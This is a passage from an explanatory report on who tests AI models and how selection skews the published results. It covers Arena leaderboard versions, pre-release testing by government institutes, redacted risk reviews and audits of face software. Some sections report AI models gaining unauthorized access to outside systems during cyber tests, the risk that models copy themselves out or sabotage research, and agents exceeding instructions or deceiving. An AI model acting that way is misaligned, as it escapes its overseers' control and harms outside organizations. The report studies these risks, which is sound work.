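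The rules do not require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tested or how they scored.

### What publishing every submission would change

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Willison suggested a footnote for the top model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and all their scores.

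The number of versions tested would alone let readers estimate how much luck had raised the launch score. If a developer had tested 27 versions and σ was five points, readers could subtract about ten points. The full set of scores would also help them distinguish luck from real differences in how well the versions suited Arena's voters. If the 27 scores had a standard deviation of about five points, voting error could explain all of the variation. If it was 20 points, most of the variation would be real, and readers would know that the developer had found a version that suited those voters unusually well. Publishing all the scores would also give the ranking a complete list of entries, much as advance registration does for drug trials.

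A limit of three versions would remove only a little over half of the error that comes from testing 27. In the table, the best of three equally good versions gains 0.85σ from luck, and the best of 27 gains 2.00σ.

Developers could avoid both remedies by paying their own panels of users to compare versions and then submitting only the winner, so that the published list would show one entry. Luck in the private comparison would not raise the winner's Arena score, because it would start there without votes. But selecting the version the panel preferred would still raise the score to the extent that the panel shared the tastes of Arena's visitors.

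Arena also has a financial reason not to publish everything. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and some of these customers might go elsewhere if every poor score became public. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's annualized revenue from these sales reached $100 million by June 2026.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that would not require Arena to publish failed versions. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,400 and the second 1,410, the second is cut to 1,400. The extra copy brings no advantage, because the developer had to rank the copies without knowing which would be lucky. Developers might misreport their rankings, however. For example, a developer whose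 open-weight model could win its own category might rank it above a stronger closed model, so that an unlucky score for the closed model wouldn't lower the open-weight model's score. The method also doesn't stop developers from choosing versions to suit voters' taste, since a developer that knows which version voters prefer can rank it first.

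## Frontier AI models before release: who is tested and who is not

Outsiders can test an unreleased frontier model only if its developer gives them access. The developer therefore decides whether to enter a test, what to submit and, in most cases, what the public learns. In pre-deployment testing, external evaluators look mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public release, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch.

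### The testers and their agreements

The best-known testers are two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, first gained access in 2024 through voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms. The announcement of the new agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release, so companies may have had reasons to cooperate besides safety. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, but NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every model.

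Private groups do much of the remaining testing. METR studies whether AI systems could carry out AI research by themselves or escape human control. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Irregular tests their hacking skills. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline. Google DeepMind also pays its testers, and both companies say payment never depends on the findings.

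### Which companies name a tester

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has produced the closest thing to an overview of this testing. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and lists who tested each one's flagship model before release. The table shows the index's entries beside those from the previous edition, Winter 2025.

| Company | Index of winter 2025 | Index of summer 2026 |
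|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK AISI, Apollo | Claude Opus 4.7: UK AISI |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named testers, including UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo | GPT-5.5: seven named testers, including UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tested, no names given | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Llama 4: no mention of testing | Muse Spark: eight named firms, including Apollo and Irregular |
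| xAI | Grok 4: tested, no names given | Grok 4.1: nothing in the system card |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese state academy | GLM 5: no testing commissioned |
| DeepSeek | R1: no mention of testing | V4: no mention of testing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: no mention of testing | Qwen 3.5 Max: no mention of testing |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Mistral Large 3: no mention of testing |

(A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests.)

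By summer 2026, four of the nine companies named their testers. Google DeepMind had begun to do so, and Meta, which had previously not mentioned testing, named eight firms. Those eight did not all examine the model in the same way. Meta lists Deloitte, for example, as one of four firms whose work on biological risks included designing experiments and interpreting results.

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Since then, UK AISI has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, without sending it to the institute. A company's entry can therefore change from one release to the next.

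### A survey that companies could skip

Some of the information about who is tested comes from a voluntary survey, so it has a selection effect of its own. The Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to nine companies in April 2026, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The institute could not check the answers and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

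xAI shows how much can depend on a reply. In 2025 it answered that outsiders had tested Grok 4, and that one of them had access for more than five weeks, the longest period any company reported. In 2026 it did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and its entry became nearly blank. xAI may have stopped commissioning tests, or it may only have stopped answering questions about them. Its agreement with CAISI, signed that May, suggests that it had not given up external evaluation altogether.

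Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no independent testing of its latest model. For the previous index, it had named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. The 2026 question asked only about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, so Z.ai may have left out the academy this time. Either way, its answer makes it look worse than three companies that sent no reply and for which the institute found no public mention of testing.

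For the summer index, four companies reported external testing, one reported none, and the status of four is unknown. By Manski's method, the share with external testing is therefore between 44% and 89%. This range covers only nine companies and one flagship model from each. The institute chose the companies by their place on Arena's ranking in April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models and their region. Microsoft is not included, although it has an agreement with CAISI.

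### Models that work inside the company first

A model with a tick in the map may already have been in wide use inside its developer before any outsider finished testing it. OpenAI reported that external testers finished their work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company already had access. Meta reported the opposite order for Muse Spark. The index does not give the order for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

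Internal deployment matters because the model may have access to a company's code, computers and research. OpenAI acknowledged in the survey that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might, if inclined, copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research. OpenAI runs an automated monitor over its internal coding agents, but this is not an external check.

Some internal models are also stronger than any on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Model 2, which the company used only internally and, as of 15 July, considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report describes a review that models go through before internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that another of the company's safety frameworks contains nothing binding on internal deployment.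 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

METR has tried to fill this gap by examining whole companies, not only new releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's June progress report (2026) describes some of the evidence, including eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also graded real incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

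The pilot covered systems that release tests miss, but its four participants are the same four companies that name their testers in the summer index. It therefore provides more information about the companies that volunteered but none about the other five.

### Small updates

Developers also decide whether a new version differs enough from the last one to need a full set of tests. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that the model card did not mention them. The company considered Gemini 3 Pro its most recent new flagship under its safety framework, and the 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details.

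Anthropic likewise reported controlled trials with people for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. In these trials, some participants attempt a task, such as planning laboratory work with a virus, with the model's help and others without it. These are the developer's own tests, but the omission shows which tests a company drops when it considers an update small.

Skipping an expensive trial is reasonable if the new version is barely more capable than the one before it. But several small gains in capability can add up to a large one without any single version prompting a full evaluation, and a tester who sees only the first version in a series would not notice the total change.

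### What a tester can learn in a week

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access, often all that external testers have, lets them send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers a full view of those workings and lets them train the model further.

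The version of a model that testers receive also affects the result. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The most access Google DeepMind reported giving was to a model with its safety filters switched off. Such a model may still refuse a request because of its training, and the tester then has to work out whether it could have done the task.

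Testers often have little time as well. The longest continuous access any tester had to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind had allowed more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other testers of these models may have had much less. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix faults in their own software.

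Short access mostly leads testers to underestimate what a model can do. Testers who get a model to break into a realistic computer network on their second day have shown that it can, but a model that fails all week might still have succeeded in the third week with a better prompt or better tools. Charnock and colleagues note that limited access can also lead testers to overestimate a danger, because they lack the context to interpret what they see. Missing an ability is the more serious error when a company is about to release the model.

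External testers sometimes decline to evaluate a model, so a tester's absence is not always the developer's decision. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the staff time and partly because it was already running a longer assessment with OpenAI.

### Subjects that the tests leave out

Most of the external tests in the index concern hacking, biological weapons or deception, although Microsoft's testers examined GPT-5 for psychosocial harms and Google DeepMind's testers covered some risks to society. A model can have several external testers and still be released without any outsider checking whether it treats groups of people differently or reveals private data.

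*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers and outsiders report on these impacts. It covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scored the detail of each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough to understand the result and its context) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

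Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for third-party papers by subject, so the papers they found already dealt with that subject. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports covered the subject, and scored anything left out as zero. The difference in averages therefore exaggerates how much more thorough third-party evaluators are.

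The changes over time do not have this problem, because they are measured against developers' own past reports. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

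The researchers also interviewed ten people at organizations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports.

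Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps after release. They can test a public model for bias, but they cannot measure the energy used to train it unless the developer provides data. They concentrate on popular models, mainly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so a little-used model may get no attention. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint reports by developers and testers such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo because those reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The tests with the best access before release therefore mostly cover different subjects from those that developers report on least well.

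### Who decides what the public reads

Developers keep considerable control over how the results are published. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need its approval to publish anything from before release. Anthropic lets testers publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the findings and has the final say over the wording. The survey also offered the option of promising in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions, which none of these three companies chose.

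A company that controls what an evaluator publishes does not always change the conclusions. METR wrote that OpenAI's review of one report on an OpenAI model had not led METR to alter its findings or tone. Readers know this only because METR said so. When a developer summarizes an evaluator's findings itself, readers cannot tell from the summary what was left out.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a rare view of what the public versions leave out. In these reports, Anthropic makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and it publishes them with some passages removed. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with the changes described in the update.

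Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, then examined the internal version of the August report on behalf of METR. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

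The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers still judged the overall risk to be low, but the examples reduced how much that judgement should rest on the monitoring. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding them, leaving them out made the safeguards look better than they were. This case covers only one section of one company's report, and it became known only because an outsider saw both versions.

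The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report. They could judge its argument but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Later reviewers had much better access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. The company would have no veto over the risk analysis METR published, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

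METR used non-public data from Anthropic for two reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The greater access came with more redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to keep confidential anything "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, state that redactions had taken place and describe the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than a silent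 omission, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself thought was open to several interpretations.

Few developers allow even this. In the summer index, the institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had hired outsiders to check its safety evaluations of its flagship model.

### Why nobody can calculate a coverage rate

The share of frontier models that had an external evaluation before release cannot be calculated from public information, which includes neither the number of models tested nor the number that could have been tested.

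The minister Kanishka Narayan answered a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He said the government would not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aimed to publish results where it could (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

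The published totals are of little help in working out what share of released models were tested before release. UK AISI has counted more than 30 models and CAISI more than 40 evaluations, but adding the two would count some models twice, because both bodies tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI may also have evaluated one model several times, and its total includes tests after release. Some of the models it tested had still not been released, so they should not be counted in that share.

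The total number of frontier models is no easier to find. Anyone counting them would have to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is a new model or an update, whether Model 2 counts even though nobody outside Anthropic can buy it, and how capable a model must be to qualify. Only developers know about most of the doubtful cases.

Some of the secrecy has a good purpose, because a government that announced it had found a way around a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. But a list of model names and test dates would reveal far less than the results. The list could still give away a company's upcoming release, which is a commercial reason to delay publishing it but not to withhold it permanently.

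### The developers' reasons for limits

Charnock and colleagues describe several risks that wider access creates for developers, including leaks of secrets. Testers who see the probabilities of a model's next words may be able to work out its size and design. Those who study its safety filters learn how to get past them. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

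Testing can also go wrong without any leak. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is normal in such tests, they were running without the public versions' safeguards. UK AISI reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5.

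A developer could fairly cite these incidents as a reason to choose testers carefully, but they also show a benefit of outside review. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four cases. Anthropic found the fourth after its staff came across overlooked transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

The other reasons are staff time and speed. Employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the testers, and a long evaluation can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and a single contact person for each evaluation. They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. Volunteering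 doesn't support that conclusion, because a company may volunteer only as long as it can keep the access narrow.

### Which way the results probably lean

Companies with external testers probably look safer than the field as a whole. The summer index can be used for a rough check because it also grades companies on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use, but not external testing. On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, the four companies that name their testers average 1.85 and the other five average 0.82. The average for all nine is 1.28, so judging them all by those four would overstate the average by more than half a grade point.

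This evidence is thin because it covers only nine companies, the grades are expert opinions, and the groups overlap. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C−, but Meta, with its eight named firms, got a D−. Still, the direction agrees with METR's finding about the withheld examples. Choosing whether to take part and choosing what to publish both seem to make safeguards look stronger than they are.

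How selection affects capability results depends on the comparison. The companies that volunteer make many of the strongest models, so their results overstate what a typical model can do. UK AISI found this pattern when it compared closed models with open-weight ones.

The best published results probably understate what the strongest existing model can do. Testers miss some abilities of the models they see because their access is short and the models still refuse some requests. Some of the most capable models are still used only inside the companies that built them. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but the public has not seen the scores.

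## Britain's early access to American models, September and October 2026

Governments can also influence which models an external tester sees. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked two American companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers, and the companies have said very little.

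### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

On 1 September, Anthropic released two forms of the same model, described in its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block certain requests about biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available only to vetted users. Anthropic wrote that the two had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released.

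The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the launch, although it had given access to comparable American organizations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time that a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks but had no access to Mythos 5.1 either.

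The British government did not publicly criticize Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. The reported withholding of Mythos 5.1 could still have been an exception.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported the White House request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

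On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the *Telegraph* also reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, and that UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's report had concerned only Anthropic and OpenAI.

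### The reasons given, and what remains unconfirmed

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first, to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", in part because the developers were American.

On this account, the policy only set the order of testing. That would be consistent with UK AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra, if American testers had already finished with it. But if a company launches a model as soon as the American review ends, British testers have no time to test it before release, so the policy can have the same effect as a ban.

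Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. This suggests that the government had some say in who received the model, but it does not show that anyone told Anthropic to leave out UK AISI. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

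Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted the omission of Mythos 5.1. This is uncertain because Anthropic released the model on 1 September and the request became public on 24 September. The White House may have asked earlier, as the official's remark about a standing policy implies.

Anthropic also had reason to be cautious without being asked, and might have hesitated to give its next model to even a friendly foreign government. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had directed it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

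The June directive also makes it hard to say how voluntary the later arrangement was. Reuters describes a request, while Butcher describes an order. RUSI notes that the government can order companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily, and that companies have a commercial reason to agree, since early cooperation with the US government can help them win contracts.

Nobody has publicly confirmed whether OpenAI complied. Kelly reported that UK AISI would not get the models launched on 22 September, but based this on Politico's story. Neither company had replied to requests for confirmation.

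The length of the interruption is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

### What the public lost

In April 2026, UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos series, and published the result in the month the model launched. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%).

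When Mythos 5.1 came out, no such British result was public. Anthropic reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own hacking evaluations. It also cited external testing by METR, but that testing concerned the automation of AI research. Readers therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's tests to judge the hacking ability of what it considered its strongest model. The American organizations that reportedly had access could have filled this gap only by publishing their findings.

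UK AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1 after release, as any customer could, and Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to block risky hacking requests, so the test would have revealed more about those safeguards than about what someone with Mythos 5.1 could do.

The choice of tester matters too, because testers differ in staff and skill. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the American findings would be a poor substitute for the missing British ones even if they were public.

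Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such cases because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web points out that a government with this view could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

### The rules that the White House did not publish

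According to RUSI, an executive order in early June established voluntary previews, in which developers show certain models to the US government before any other partner sees them. The threshold that determines which models count is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given model qualified for a preview.

The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not made the framework public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organizations from both the left and the right had by then asked for its release in a joint letter, warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

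The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, also sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the rules, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had reportedly asked the companies to withhold their models from the British.

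In November, a further report raised doubts about the independence of the American testers. Officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). This does not show that anyone changed or suppressed a result. But if CAISSI stays silent about a model, outsiders now have to consider whether the White House had political reasons, in addition to whether the developer wanted confidentiality or the testers saw a security risk.

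### How secret results affect the public record

Suppose a government tests eight of ten new models and finds that five of them can break into a well-defended network. It publishes the results for five models, of which two can do it. It keeps the other three results secret, and all three of those models can do it. With no assumption about the results they have not seen, the public and the officials can infer the following:

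| | Results seen | Models that can break in | Possible share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5 | 2 | 20% to 70% |
| Officials | 8 | 5 | 50% to 70% |

The public's range would be the same if the developers had never submitted the three secret models. Someone who assumed the published results were typical would estimate the share at 40%, but officials already know it is at least 50%.

In the example, the government withholds the most alarming results. A security agency has good reason to do so, because those results are the most useful to an attacker. The published results therefore make models look less dangerous than they are. A developer that hides evidence of weak safeguards skews the record in the same direction, though for a worse reason.

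Secrecy can still be the right choice. A secret test can protect people better than no test, because the developer can fix a flaw before release and the government can repair its own systems before attackers get a similar model. Publishing a working attack method early could let attackers use it before those repairs are made. Each additional tester also raises the risk of leaks. Even RUSI, which criticizes how governments and companies now restrict access, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting the people who use the most capable models and controlling where they use them.

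These arguments justify a delay or a redacted report more easily than excluding an ally's testers. Britain also has systems to secure before a new model spreads, and UK AISI had already handled earlier models in the series. The case for keeping the whole framework secret is weaker still. Adversaries might learn from an exact threshold which abilities worry American officials most, but they would gain little from knowing which body tests a model first, how long it has to run the tests, or who decides whether to publish the result.

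### Access since October

UK AISI appears to have regained at least some of its access. Anthropic released the next model in the series on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and listed a section on testing by UK AISI. Developers usually publish a system card together with the model, so the institute probably had access to Mythos 5.2 before its release.

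On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published hacking results for three OpenAI models. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and not deliberately planted any way in, so a model had to find a weakness they did not know about. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it.

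Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a 75% success rate would have about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions sold to the public.

The institute's summary does not date the tests, so it does not show whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The report appeared about three months after the pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra that the Cabinet Office had mentioned, although the institute may have run the reported test later. Publication was still useful because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, and that warning would have been harder to justify in public if the result had stayed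 secret.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI still cannot compel a company to share a model and would need new legislation to do so. They suggest that it should depend less on early access, for instance by helping British testing companies become trusted providers. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The companies can still decline, and the White House could again ask them to do so.

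## Testing without consent: commercial face software and Chinese open-weight models

Testers need a developer's cooperation only for systems that ordinary customers can't get. Once a product is on sale or a model is free to download, outsiders can test it and publish what they find without the developer's consent. The developer can then no longer choose whether the system is tested or whether the public sees the result, but still decides what to release and when.

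### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. All three companies offered this software as an online service that labels photographs sent by a customer's program. None of them had reported in its documentation how the software performed on existing tests of this task. The audit did not include Google because it had no public gender classifier.

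In one standard set of test photographs, 86% of the people had lighter skin. NIST had compared the accuracy of gender classifiers by country of origin, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colours and their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

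The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified in April and May 2017.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row would have learned little about these differences. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors.

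The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistently high in quality and included people of all skin types. The programs still misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men, so picture quality cannot explain most of the gap. Official portraits are easy to classify because the light is good and people face the camera, so error rates on everyday photographs were probably higher.

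### What changed after the audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small American company.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
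|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

The average for the three audited companies fell from 30% to 7.5%. The other two averaged 27%, close to the audited companies' starting average. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably influenced at least those two.

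This is suggestive evidence that testing changes products, but nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Nobody had measured either company in 2017, so both may have improved by 2018 too. If Amazon had started at 50%, it would have improved more than IBM. Amazon and Kairos could also read the first study, so the comparison can at most show the effect of being named in it. IBM released its new version only 66 days after the warning, so it may have started work on it beforehand.

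Some of the improvement could also be specific to this kind of test. The researchers had not shared their photographs, but IBM assembled a similar set by following the instructions in their paper. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. They found that the rates differed mainly because IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Both figures can be accurate, but IBM's applies only to customers who discard all less confident answers.

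Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching faces, which is how police use the software, and that the researchers had not tested its latest version. Amazon is right that a program can be poor at one task and good at the other. But this does not show that its matching worked equally well across demographic groups, and NIST's 2019 study found differences between groups in most of the matching software it tested. Raji and Buolamwini also warn against assuming that progress on one task carries over to another. They had tested the version Amazon was selling at the time, and a company that updates its service often can object to any audit on the grounds that it missed the latest version. Amazon had not entered NIST's test, so it had no score there to compare with their results.

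### Chinese models on American government servers

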